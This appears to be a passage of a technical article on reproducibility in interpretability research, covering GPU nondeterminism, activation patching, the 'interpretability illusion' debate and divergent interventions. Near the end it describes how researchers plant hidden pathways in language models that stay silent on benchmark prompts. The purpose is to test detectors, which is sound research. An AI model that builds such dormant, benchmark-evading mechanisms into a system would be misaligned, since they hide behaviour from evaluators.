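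A kernel is batch-invariant if its result for one request doesn't depend on the size of the batch. Most standard kernels for matrix multiplication are not. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab, the first row of a matrix product changed by as much as 1,669 when the GPU computed it alone instead of with 2,047 other rows. Each entry was the sum of 4,096 products, with magnitudes up to a million, that largely cancelled out, which magnifies rounding errors. Each way of computing the row gave the same result every time the program ran.

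A server's load sets the batch size, which sets the order in which numbers are added and therefore how the sums are rounded. The server is deterministic given all its requests, but it looks random to each user because they cannot see how many other people are using it.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Alibaba's large model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The lab set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most probable token (unit of text). The 1,000 answers included 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". Rounding had reversed the order of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities, and the texts diverged from there. With batch-invariant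 kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

These kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, attention, the step in which a model draws on earlier tokens, may need to sum over 1,000 of them. The kernel always splits that sum into three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232, rather than into the number of equal pieces that would best fill the chip.

The fix slowed the software down. Thinking Machines Lab timed it on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, where 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the default software and 55 with the first deterministic version. A better attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than the default. The slowdown has since become less of an obstacle. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describe deterministic modes in two popular programs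 for running language models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and use, with minimal loss of performance.

### What the researcher has to hold fixed

Researchers who run a model on their own machine may not need special kernels, because they can choose the batch. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran ordinary software with no determinism settings. Repeated runs were bit-identical as long as the GPU model, the software versions, the number format of the weights, the division of the model among GPUs and the batch size stayed the same. Two A100 cards at different hosting companies gave identical results. The content of the other requests in the batch never affected the results. The only true randomness came from atomic additions in certain kernels for models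 with weights compressed to integers.

When Cankaya updated CUDA, Nvidia's software for its GPUs, from version 11.8 to 12.1, a model's activations changed by 1–5%. A researcher who recorded a run without the instrument before such an update, and a run with it afterwards, would mistake this change for distortion caused by the instrument.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how far activations move when only the batch size changes, using three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In bfloat16, the change was typically 0.5% to 1.3% of the activation vector's length. In float16, another 16-bit format, it was about eight times smaller, as expected from its three extra bits of precision (2³ = 8). With 32 bits, at least 99.9% of the activation vectors at the end of the prompt were identical in two of the models, and those in the third typically differed by less than one part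 in a million. Switching to 32 bits is therefore a simple precaution when the model fits in memory.

Small differences in activations become large once the model starts generating text. When Khatri changed the batch size in bfloat16, the 20th generated token differed between the two runs in 25% of cases. This divergence also affected probes that classified messages from the model's activations. Across all the changes of batch size and number format, only 0.076% of the probes' classifications changed when they used activations from the end of the prompt. At the 20th generated token, 0.15% changed where the two runs had the same text at the sampled positions, and 12.9% changed where the texts had diverged. Almost all of the apparent instability came from the probes reading different text. Researchers can avoid this by making both runs process the same tokens, a technique called teacher forcing.

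### The same model on another GPU

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three models on three types of Nvidia GPU with identical software, always choosing the most probable token. At least two of the GPUs produced different text for between 31% and 100% of the problems, depending on the model and the test. The GPU types use different kernels, and their matrix-multiplication circuits round intermediate results differently.

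Whether the text changes depends on how close the scores of the top two tokens are. Let *Δ* be the amount, in nats, by which the gap between those scores differs between two GPUs. The model's choice can change only if *Δ* is at least as large as the gap and the shift narrows it. Cooper and colleagues found gaps below 0.1 nats at about 1% of positions, while the typical *Δ* in bfloat16 was 0.063. An earlier remedy, calculating in 32 bits, reduced the typical *Δ* to a few hundred-thousandths of a nat. Text then differed on at most 0.51% of the problems in any test. The number of near-ties shrinks only in proportion to the gap, so ten times more precision gives about ten times fewer changes but never rules them out.

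Cooper and colleagues' own method, ReproFuse, fixes the order of every addition in the linear layers, the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation. In their tests, the outputs of these layers were identical to the last bit on all three GPUs. Across the twelve combinations of model and test, only one problem still produced different text, and they traced it to the attention kernel, which ReproFuse does not change. Matching text does not guarantee matching activations. In comparisons between an H100 and another GPU, the gap between the top two tokens was exactly equal at only 9.6% of positions. A researcher who subtracts activations recorded on different GPUs would still see differences not caused by the instrument.

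Researchers can also reproduce one chip's arithmetic on another. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) exactly reproduced matrix multiplications from three generations of Nvidia GPU on a CPU. Cankaya did the same for whole blocks of a language model and found no differences among 71 million intermediate values in one attention block. Such emulation is too slow for routine experiments, but someone without the original GPU could use it to check a published result.

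Differences between machines can come from the input rather than from numerical computation. Llama 3.2, one of the models that Cooper and colleagues tested, normally receives the current date as part of its instructions. In tests that ran into a second day, up to 37.6% of the prompts appeared to give different results on different GPUs, but the model had received different text. To claim that two runs had the same input, a researcher should compare the tokens that entered the model.

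### A rerun that changed the findings

Rounding can matter much more when an experiment includes training. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in language models, so they knew which interventions had succeeded through one. They used AUROC to score several methods for detecting these wrong-mechanism successes. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

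They ran one GPT-2 configuration on a consumer GPU and again on an H20, a data-centre GPU, with the same code, settings and random seed. An earlier detector's score fell from 0.72 to 0.51, hardly better than guessing, and their own main detector's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76. Wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 successful interventions (24%) to 66 of 853 (8%).

GPT-2 ran in 32-bit precision, so rounding in a single forward pass is unlikely to explain changes this large. Liu and Chen attribute them to two procedures that run before the measurement: singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the main directions in which data vary, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the direction along which the researcher intervenes. Each DAS training step starts from the result of the previous one, so a difference in the last digits can grow over hundreds of steps. The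 run on the second GPU therefore probably tested somewhat different interventions, not just the same ones with different rounding.

One rerun cannot show how much such scores usually vary, or whether a new random seed on the original GPU would have changed them as much. Liu and Chen respond sensibly by reporting averages over many configurations. Saving the trained directions and loading them on the second GPU would also help. If the scores then agreed, the difference would have come from training.

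### Sampling, surroundings and training

Most chatbots don't run at temperature zero. They are designed to draw each token at random according to its probability. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that the resulting variation is reproducible. A formula generates the draws from a number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same draws if everything else about the run, including the probabilities, is the same.

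A researcher can compare a network with and without an instrument by using the same random number in both runs. Suppose the network answers "yes" with probability 0.7 without the instrument and 0.6 with it, and otherwise answers "no". The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if the number is below the probability. If each run draws its own number, the answers differ 46% of the time (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), mostly by chance. If both runs use the same number, the answers differ only when it falls between 0.6 and 0.7, which happens 10% of the time, and the instrument causes all of those differences.

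*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) applies this idea to comparisons between whole models, without extra computation. According to *Scoring What Matters* (2026), such coupling reaches the same benchmark conclusions with fewer samples, although rankings based on pairwise comparisons can change. The benefit probably fades over a long answer, because once two texts diverge, the same random numbers apply to different choices. Rounding can also interfere. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found that it shifts token probabilities noticeably when they lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less when they are near 0 or 1.

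Agents, which are models that use tools such as web browsers and code editors, bring in variation from outside the network. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports running each of six agent set-ups ten times on SWE-Bench-Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Some of this variation may come from the tools and their timing. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists delays, usage limits and unstable responses among the possible causes.

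Fixing the random seed does not prevent a web page from changing between runs. Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording the tools' outputs and replaying them, or working from a saved copy of the environment. The saved copy is better for interventions, because a recording holds results only for the actions the agent took the first time, and a successful intervention may well make the agent do something else.

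The true counterpart of a biological replicate is a network trained again from a different seed. A new seed changes the starting weights and usually the order of the training examples, and may also change which features the network learns. Even with the same seed, training can produce a different network. Khatri cites earlier studies in which numerical differences during training produced about as much variation as a change of seed. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what determines the finished weights, including the data, the code, the random numbers actually drawn, the software and the hardware. Someone who has only the weights can repeat any run of that network but cannot train it again from another seed. Few people could afford to retrain the largest models even if they had everything else they needed, so many findings about these models come from a single trained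 network.

### A procedure for comparing two runs

For an experiment on a single network, the following steps keep most of these sources of variation out of the comparison.

1. Record the GPU model, software versions, number format, division among GPUs and batch size, and save the exact tokens that enter the model.
2. Run the untouched network and the network with the instrument one after the other, in batches of the same size and length, with the input in the same position. Position matters because some kernels treat different places in a batch differently.
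3. Attach a sham hook to the untouched run. Hooks can be incompatible with some of the software's optimisations, so attaching one to only one of the runs could change the rounding.
4. Repeat the untouched run several times and measure how much the results differ. This is the noise floor.
5. Make both runs read the same text when comparing activations. When comparing sampled answers, give both runs the same random numbers, and repeat with many seeds.
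6. Save any directions or bases that required training, and reuse them.

If everything stays fixed, the noise floor should be exactly zero. It also helps to measure the floor across conditions that shouldn't matter, such as different batch sizes. Suppose the toy network's untouched output is 4.99, 5.00 and 5.02 at three batch sizes, a range of 0.03. The earlier reconstruction lowered the output by 0.2, which is well beyond that range. An effect of 0.02 could still be real at a fixed batch size, but it would be no larger than the change a busier server could cause by altering the batch size, and it would be hard to argue that we learn much from it about how the network works.

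The floor also depends on the measure. Khatri found no consistent direction in the rounding noise, so it should largely cancel when a researcher averages signed differences over many inputs. It cannot cancel in the KL divergence, which is small but positive on average even between two untouched runs with slightly different rounding, so the researcher has to compare the instrument's divergence with that value instead of zero. Fu and colleagues suggest reporting both the standard deviation and the range of each token's probability over repeated runs, since the range shows rare large shifts.

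### When the model is behind an interface

Many commercial models are available only through an interface that returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens, so outsiders lose full observability. They cannot attach a probe, overwrite an activation, install a sham hook or list an intervention's side effects. If the interface returns probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, they cannot calculate the full divergence between two outputs. Software may limit access as well as company policy. According to Cankaya, vLLM's public interface returns only log-probabilities.

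Outsiders usually lose determinism too, because the provider controls the batch size, the GPUs and the software, and may change any of them without notice. Setting a seed doesn't solve this. Outsiders can still work more like biologists, by sending the same question many times, estimating the noise floor and testing whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance. With enough repetitions they can detect small changes in behaviour, but they cannot trace a change to anything inside the network.

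Cankaya proposes that a developer record a short digital fingerprint of an activation vector from deep in the network, along with the run's batch size and other settings. An auditor with the weights could then recompute the vector and confirm that the run took place as the developer described.

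## How can an intervention give the right answer through the wrong mechanism?

If a researcher removes every source of variation between runs, intervenes on a network and records every activation, the measured effect of the intervention is exact. But the intervention may put the network in a state that no ordinary input produces, and most interpretability researchers want to understand the natural mechanism, the computation the network performs on ordinary inputs. In such a state, the output may change as predicted through a hidden pathway, a route that ordinary inputs do not use. That result can look like a confirmation, even with a complete record.

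### Patching along a direction

A network often spreads one piece of information over many activations. Researchers therefore patch along a direction, changing how far the activations extend in that direction and leaving everything at right angles to it alone. If *v* is a vector of length 1 and *h* is the vector of activations, that extent is the dot product *v*·*h*, the sum of the products of matching entries. Patching from a run with activations *h*′ into a run with activations *h* gives

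*h*_patched = *h* + (*v*·*h*′ − *v*·*h*) *v*.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how an intervention can give the right answer through the wrong mechanism, using a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes one number, *x*, and computes three hidden activations, (*x*, 0, *x*). Its output is the sum of these activations weighted by (0, 2, 1), which is 0·*x* + 2·0 + 1·*x* = *x*.

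Only the third unit carries *x* to the output. The first unit also holds *x*, but its output weight is 0, so it is disconnected. The second unit has an output weight of 2 and could affect the output, but its activation is 0 for every input. Patching the third unit from an input *x*′ changes the output to *x*′.

Now suppose the researcher patches along *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores the third unit altogether. With *x* = 1 and *x*′ = 5, the steps are:

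1. The extent along *v* is *x*/√2 in the original run and *x*′/√2 in the other. The difference is (*x*′ − *x*)/√2, or 4/√2.
2. Multiplying this difference by *v* gives ((*x*′ − *x*)/2, (*x*′ − *x*)/2, 0), or (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding that to the original activations gives ((*x* + *x*′)/2, (*x*′ − *x*)/2, *x*), or (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2·(*x*′ − *x*)/2 + *x* = *x*′. In numbers, 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

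The output is exactly *x*′ for every pair of inputs, so the test confirms the hypothesis that the network carries *x* along this direction. But when *x* = 1 and *x*′ = 5, the third unit still holds 1, and the second unit supplies the missing 4. In an ordinary run on the input 5, the activations are (5, 0, 5), so the second unit contributes nothing.

Patching the first unit alone has no effect because it is disconnected from the output, and patching the second alone has none because it is 0 for both inputs. Patching along the diagonal direction has an effect because the first unit differs between the inputs and the second influences the output. Replacing both units with their values from the other run changes the activations to (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. Patching a direction can therefore have a large effect even when replacing all the units it spans has none.

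The complete record contains a clue, since the second unit is 2 after the patch and 0 in every ordinary run. Such a clue is much harder to find in a large network, where an intervention changes thousands of later activations, most of which also vary on ordinary inputs. A researcher who checks only the output will not look for it.

### How DAS chooses a direction

Researchers rarely pick such directions by hand. They often find them with distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail.

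1. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a simple program with named variables, such as one that stores which of two names came first in a sentence.
2. The network runs on two inputs, a target and a source, and the researcher saves the activations of both at a chosen layer.
3. A matrix converts both sets of activations to new coordinates. The researcher assigns some of these coordinates to the variable and leaves the rest for everything else.
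4. The software copies the variable's coordinates from the source into the target, converts the result back to ordinary activations and lets the network finish the run.
5. The program supplies the answer that the network should give if the variable had its source value. Training adjusts the matrix in small steps to make that answer more probable, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

The researcher then tests the trained matrix on new pairs of inputs. The share of the network's answers that match the program's is called the interchange intervention accuracy. DAS usually restricts the matrix to a rotation, because a sufficiently flexible conversion could make almost any hypothesis fit.

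Training rewards the right output, however the network arrives at it. In the toy network, any direction (*a*, *b*, *c*) of length 1 gets a perfect score if (*a* + *c*)(2*b* + *c*) = 1. The third unit alone satisfies this equation, as do the diagonal direction and infinitely many others. Training does not favour the direction that the network uses over the others.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in the smallest GPT-2, using unfinished sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. In one of them, Mary and John visit a store, John hands over some milk, and GPT-2 has to name the person who receives it. The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced much of the mechanism. Certain attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, signal the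 position of the repeated name. Heads in later layers use this signal to find and copy the other name. The signal travels through the residual stream, a running total to which every component adds its output.

The MLP of layer 8, a block that processes each position separately, lies between these two groups of heads. It had seemed to contribute little to the task. It expands 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden activations, which a matrix then maps back to 768 numbers. At least 2,304 independent directions in the hidden activations therefore have no effect on the block's output. These directions span the matrix's null space, which is the equivalent of the disconnected unit in the toy network.

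Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream, then tested both on sentences with new names, objects and templates. They also split each direction into a disconnected part and a connected part. For the residual stream, "connected" means readable by three of the later heads. GPT-2 prefers the right name by average odds of about 33 to 1. The table shows the share of that preference, in log-odds, that each patch removed.

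| What the patch replaced | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Disconnected part of that direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

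The MLP results follow the pattern of the toy network. One direction in the MLP has a sizeable effect, but most of that effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and replacing the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. The direction in the residual stream, by contrast, keeps most of its effect when only the part that can influence the output by itself remains. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers pass on at that position has to go through it, while an MLP is easier to bypass.

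They expect the problem wherever an unused MLP lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP reads the residual stream, so its activations will usually vary with the signal. Its output matrix can also write in almost any direction of the residual stream, including the one that later components read. Training can then find a direction that combines this variation with this influence, even if the MLP plays no part in the task. In another test, DAS found an even more effective direction after they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones. Such a direction can hardly be evidence of what the MLP learned.

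### An illusion, or a discovery?

Makelov and colleagues call these results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that the geometry will be common, because nothing prevents activations on ordinary inputs from varying along directions that later weights ignore, but they consider such a direction a real feature of how the network represents information.

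Their argument is easiest to follow if one describes the toy network's activations along different axes. Take (1, 1, 0)/√2 as the first axis and (−1, 1, 0)/√2 as the second, and keep the third unit as it was. The activations are now *x*/√2, −*x*/√2 and *x*, and the output weights are √2, √2 and 1. The network's output is then

*x* − *x* + *x* = *x*.

In this description, the first axis carries *x* to the output in every ordinary run, and the second axis cancels it. Patching the first axis gives *x*′ − *x* + *x* = *x*′, with no silent unit involved. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, so linear algebra gives no reason to call one of them the true mechanism.

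Makelov and colleagues discuss this view and accept that nobody has a definition of the true explanation. They still think the MLP in GPT-2 is unlikely to contain two strong signals that cancel. Similar directions should exist in every MLP between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all of those MLPs took part in the task. In a real network, the change of axes would also have to mix activations from different components, such as heads and MLPs, which other research suggests do different kinds of work. Makelov and colleagues concede that some whole attention heads partly cancel one another, so cancellation alone does not rule out a real signal.

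Wu and colleagues also apply the null-space test to the toy example. They split the "correct" direction, (0, 0, 1), into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a connected part (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along the connected part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the full change, so the correct direction fails the test. The misleading direction does better, with 40% on the same calculation.

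However, these figures depend on the connected part being shorter than 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives an output of 5 for both directions. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the apparent illusion larger, but in this example the illusion disappears. The test cannot separate the two directions here because the output is a single number and every direction has a connected part along the same line. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the connected part can point in 768 independent directions and where Makelov and colleagues' code did rescale it. Even there, a large disconnected part should count only as a warning, since a direction that the network really uses may have one too.

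Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as finding nothing. They point out that the preference measure can exaggerate effects, because a model whose probability for a name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 has lost half its preference without behaving any differently. GPT-2's usual preference is much stronger, and removing 46.7% of it lowers the odds from 33 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1. That change is substantial but not enough to flip most answers. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components normally share such a task, and that three contributions of this size would be enough.

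A second experiment, on facts, produced larger effects. Patching one direction in an MLP of the larger GPT-2 XL could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect. Wu and colleagues object that DAS was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it may only have learned to return one particular answer. That is a serious weakness if the aim is to find where a network stores facts, but the experiment still shows that patching such a direction can produce the intended output. The conference version of the original paper, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), adds that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. That version keeps the word "illusion", and Atticus Geiger co-wrote both it and the reply by Wu and colleagues.

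Searching for directions is still worthwhile despite these problems, because it can find signals that a network distributes across several components. When Wu and colleagues looked for the name-position signal in the attention heads of layer 8, DAS reached about 48% accuracy on the heads' combined output, but less than 20% on the two most important heads together and 0% on any single head. A researcher who patched heads one at a time would have missed this distributed signal.

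The two sides dispute the word, but they agree that the MLP's total contribution to the task is close to zero on ordinary inputs, either because it contains nothing relevant or because it contains two signals that cancel. Under either explanation, GPT-2 does not rely on this MLP to choose the name.

### Leaving the range of natural activations

In the toy network, the patch produced activations that no input can produce. Grant and colleagues call such a state divergent and show that ordinary patching can easily create one. Suppose that the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disc with centre *c* and radius *r*. Take a source at the disc's rightmost point, *c* + (*r*, 0), and a target at its top, *c* + (0, *r*). Copying the first coordinate from the source into the target gives *c* + (*r*, *r*). Its distance from the centre is

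√(*r*² + *r*²) = *r*√2,

or about 1.41*r*, which is well outside the disc.

Many other pairs of points would produce a patched point inside the disc, but a researcher who tries enough pairs will eventually produce one outside it. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex regions, only a box with its sides parallel to the axes always keeps patched points inside. In any other convex shape, the values that one coordinate can take depend on the others, and patching ignores that dependence.

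They then measured divergence for three methods in language models. They tested mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between the average activations under two conditions, and sparse autoencoder reconstructions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tested Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to give each variable, on a related model with 7 billion parameters. They measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, which is how far, on average, one would have to move the points in one set to turn it into another. For all three methods, intervened activations were farther from natural activations than comparable sets of natural activations were from each other.

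Grant and colleagues say that divergence does not make the methods invalid. The toy network shows why, since the correct patch is divergent too. It replaces the third unit and gives (1, 0, 5), although the first and third units are equal in every ordinary run. This point lies about 2.83 from the nearest natural activations, while the misleading patch produces (3, 2, 1), which is about 2.45 away. Distance therefore doesn't measure harm. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways partly to find out what does measure it.

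### When divergence is harmless

Grant and colleagues define one kind of harmless divergence precisely. Let *ψ* be the rest of the network's computation after the intervention and *X* the set of activations under study. The behavioural null-space contains every change *v* for which

*ψ*(*x* + *v*) = *ψ*(*x*) for all *x* in *X*.

Changing the toy network's first unit has no effect on the output, so the correct patch could produce an unnatural combination of activations without misleading anyone about the output.

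The definition also covers nonlinear computations. Suppose that later layers use only the sign of one activation, and that its size happens to rise and fall with a second activation. Patching may pair a high value of one with a low value of the other, which never happens naturally. The output will still be right as long as the first activation has the right sign.

But a change that is harmless to the output can still affect what happens inside *ψ*. Adding (0, 1, −2) to the toy network's activations leaves the output unchanged, because the second unit adds 2 and the third subtracts 2. A researcher who then measured each unit's contribution would get distorted results.

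### Hidden pathways and delayed effects

Grant and colleagues' example of harmful divergence uses mean-difference patching. Four activations, *h*₁ to *h*₄, feed three units, and negative results become zero:

- unit 1 = 0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5
- unit 2 = *h*₂ − 0.5
- unit 3 = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄

The network sums the three units and assigns the input to class A if the total is positive. Each class has two natural examples. The average for class A minus the average for class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the researcher adds this difference to both class B examples.

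| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first example: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second example: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first example: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second example: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first example, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second example, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

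Both patched examples now count as class A, but through different units. For the first, the whole effect comes from unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural examples. The second activates unit 1, as a natural member of class A does. The shared result therefore doesn't by itself confirm that the difference vector captures what separates the classes. A success rate would count both examples equally, so it can't show whether an intervention worked through a hidden pathway or through a unit that natural examples use.

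As a check, Grant and colleagues move the patched activations to the nearest point on the line between the two examples of A. The total falls to zero, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused the effect. But this is weaker evidence than the activity of unit 3, because the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two examples, and the network doesn't assign that average to class A either.

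A hidden pathway can also have an effect that appears only in some contexts, which Grant and colleagues call a dormant behavioural change. They extend the network to choose among classes A, B and C, and add a number *k* that depends on the context. Class C's score is unit 3 + *k* − 1, and class B's is always 0.25. On natural examples unit 3 is zero, so C can win only if *k* is above 1.25. After the patch on the first example of B, unit 3 is 0.5 and A's score is 0.25. While *k* is low, A ties with B and wins by a tie-breaking rule, but C now wins when *k* exceeds 0.75. A researcher who tested only contexts with a low *k* would see the intended answer every time and miss the change.

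Researchers cannot test every context in practice. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence outside the null-space and repeating the intervention in varied contexts.

### Training interventions to stay closer to natural states

Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce divergence during training. For each intervention, they collect natural activations from inputs where the variables already have the values that the intervention should produce. The average of these is the counterfactual latent vector, *h*_CL. If *ĥ* is the vector that the intervention produces, the counterfactual latent loss is

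*L*_CL = ½‖*ĥ* − *h*_CL‖² − ½ cos(*ĥ*, *h*_CL).

The first term penalises distance from the natural average, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. DAS minimises its usual loss plus *ε* times this loss, where the researcher chooses *ε*.

In the toy network, the extra loss would favour the direction (1, 0, 1)/√2. Patching along this direction from a run on 5 into a run on 1 gives (5, 0, 5), the same state as an ordinary run on 5, and the effect reaches the output through the third unit. But the direction also includes the first unit, which is disconnected, so even an intervention with no divergence may not isolate the part of the network that carries the effect.

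On the 7-billion-parameter model, small values of *ε* reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy. Grant and colleagues also built a version that uses only the coordinates assigned to variables and replaces the usual DAS loss. On small networks that sorted artificial data into ten classes, it reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99% with either loss. It also did better when they trained the directions on one group of classes and tested them on another. Across these experiments, greater divergence in training was associated with lower accuracy on the new classes.

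This is encouraging, but the transfer results come from simple artificial tasks. A smaller distance also makes a hidden pathway less likely but does not rule it out. The target may be poor if a class contains several distinct kinds of example. The mean-difference network, for example, did not assign the average of the two examples of A to A. Grant and colleagues present the loss as a first step and say they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

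### Why harm depends on the claim

Whether divergence is a problem depends on what the researcher concludes from the experiment. In the toy network, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 sets the output to any value the researcher wants, so it is true that this subspace can control the output, even though the second unit is inactive on ordinary inputs. Showing that the network uses this subspace to compute its output would require evidence about ordinary runs, which the patch does not provide. Similarly, the MreB helices really existed in cells with the YFP tag but were not evidence of how the untagged protein was arranged.

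Fact editing is a practical case where control may be enough. The ROME method changes one of an MLP's weight matrices so that a model gives a new answer to a factual question. Hase and colleagues found that these edits work whether or not the fact appears to be stored in the edited layer, which is puzzling if an edit overwrites the stored fact. Makelov and colleagues' explanation is that an edit can create a new route to the answer without changing the old one. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they closely approximated ROME's edits with interventions along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the interventions had almost no effect on the probability of the new answer.

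Makelov and colleagues do not count this as a fault in the editing, since an edit is supposed to change the model. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the layer had stored the fact. Someone who only wants a different answer can accept the new mechanism if it also works in other contexts and leaves unrelated answers unchanged. Dormant changes in behaviour make those conditions hard to check, so researchers can safely claim control only for the kinds of input they have tested.

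Grant and colleagues argue that no list of harmless divergences could serve every purpose, because whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. A researcher may deliberately leave the natural range, for example to test whether a supposed null-space has no effect on the output. Researchers who state their claim before the experiment can tell which divergences would undermine it.

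## Can a wrong-mechanism result be detected?

Researchers can't recognise a wrong-mechanism success from the output alone, because it is the output they predicted. Unusual activations might reveal it, but testing any such sign requires interventions whose mechanism is already known, and researchers have none for an ordinary language model. Liu and Chen therefore planted hidden pathways so that they could score several detectors, including their own, against known answers.

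### Planting a hidden pathway

Liu and Chen used GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, the open research models Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Each model chose between two answers. In the subject–verb task, it continued a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the gender task, it continued "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". A model gives every next token a score, called a logit, and the difference between the two answers' logits measures how much more likely the model is to produce one than the other. A difference of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1.

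Each intervention overwrites the activations at one layer and one position in the text, which together make up the site. It succeeds if the model switches to the other answer. The planted units lie two or four layers later. Each one computes

*a* = max(0, *u*·*x* − *b*),

where *x* is the vector of activations that reaches that layer and *u* is a fixed direction. Liu and Chen set *b* slightly above the largest value of *u*·*x* on any benchmark prompt. If that largest value is 3 and *b* is 3.2, the unit outputs zero on every benchmark prompt, so the model behaves exactly as before. An intervention that pushes *u*·*x* to 4.2 makes the unit output 1. Nothing guarantees that the unit stays silent on other text.

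The planted pathways come in four families:

- **Silent** pathways are new units that act directly on the scores of possible answers.
- **Hijack** pathways feed extra input into one existing neuron that strongly influences the answer.
- **Distributed** pathways spread the same input over 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range** pathways spread it over 128 neurons and keep each one within the range it covers on benchmark prompts, so that only the combination of values is unnatural.

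Liu and Chen label an intervention by running it once with the pathways on and once with them off. If the logit difference is 4 with the pathways on and −1 with them off, the answer flips, and the intervention is a wrong-mechanism success. If the two values are 4 and 1, the answer stays the same, but the pathways supply 3 of the 4 points. Liu and Chen call an intervention pathway-dominated when the pathways supply more than half of the difference. They ran about 1.4 million interventions.

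Planting a known fault is a positive control for the detector. Biologists can sometimes do the same, for example by attaching a deliberately sticky fluorescent protein to a protein that normally spreads evenly, then checking whether their test detects the resulting clusters. But they can seldom confirm that an added pathway stays inactive in a living cell until the experiment triggers it, and they cannot repeat the same event in the same cell with the pathway off. Liu and Chen could do both, but their control covers only the kinds of pathway they thought of planting, and it can't show how often such pathways arise in training.

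### Why distance at the site fails

The values are again AUROCs, which measure how often a detector scores a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one. Suppose a detector gives two wrong-mechanism successes scores of 9 and 4, and two genuine successes scores of 5 and 3. The wrong-mechanism success has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to give genuine successes the higher scores.

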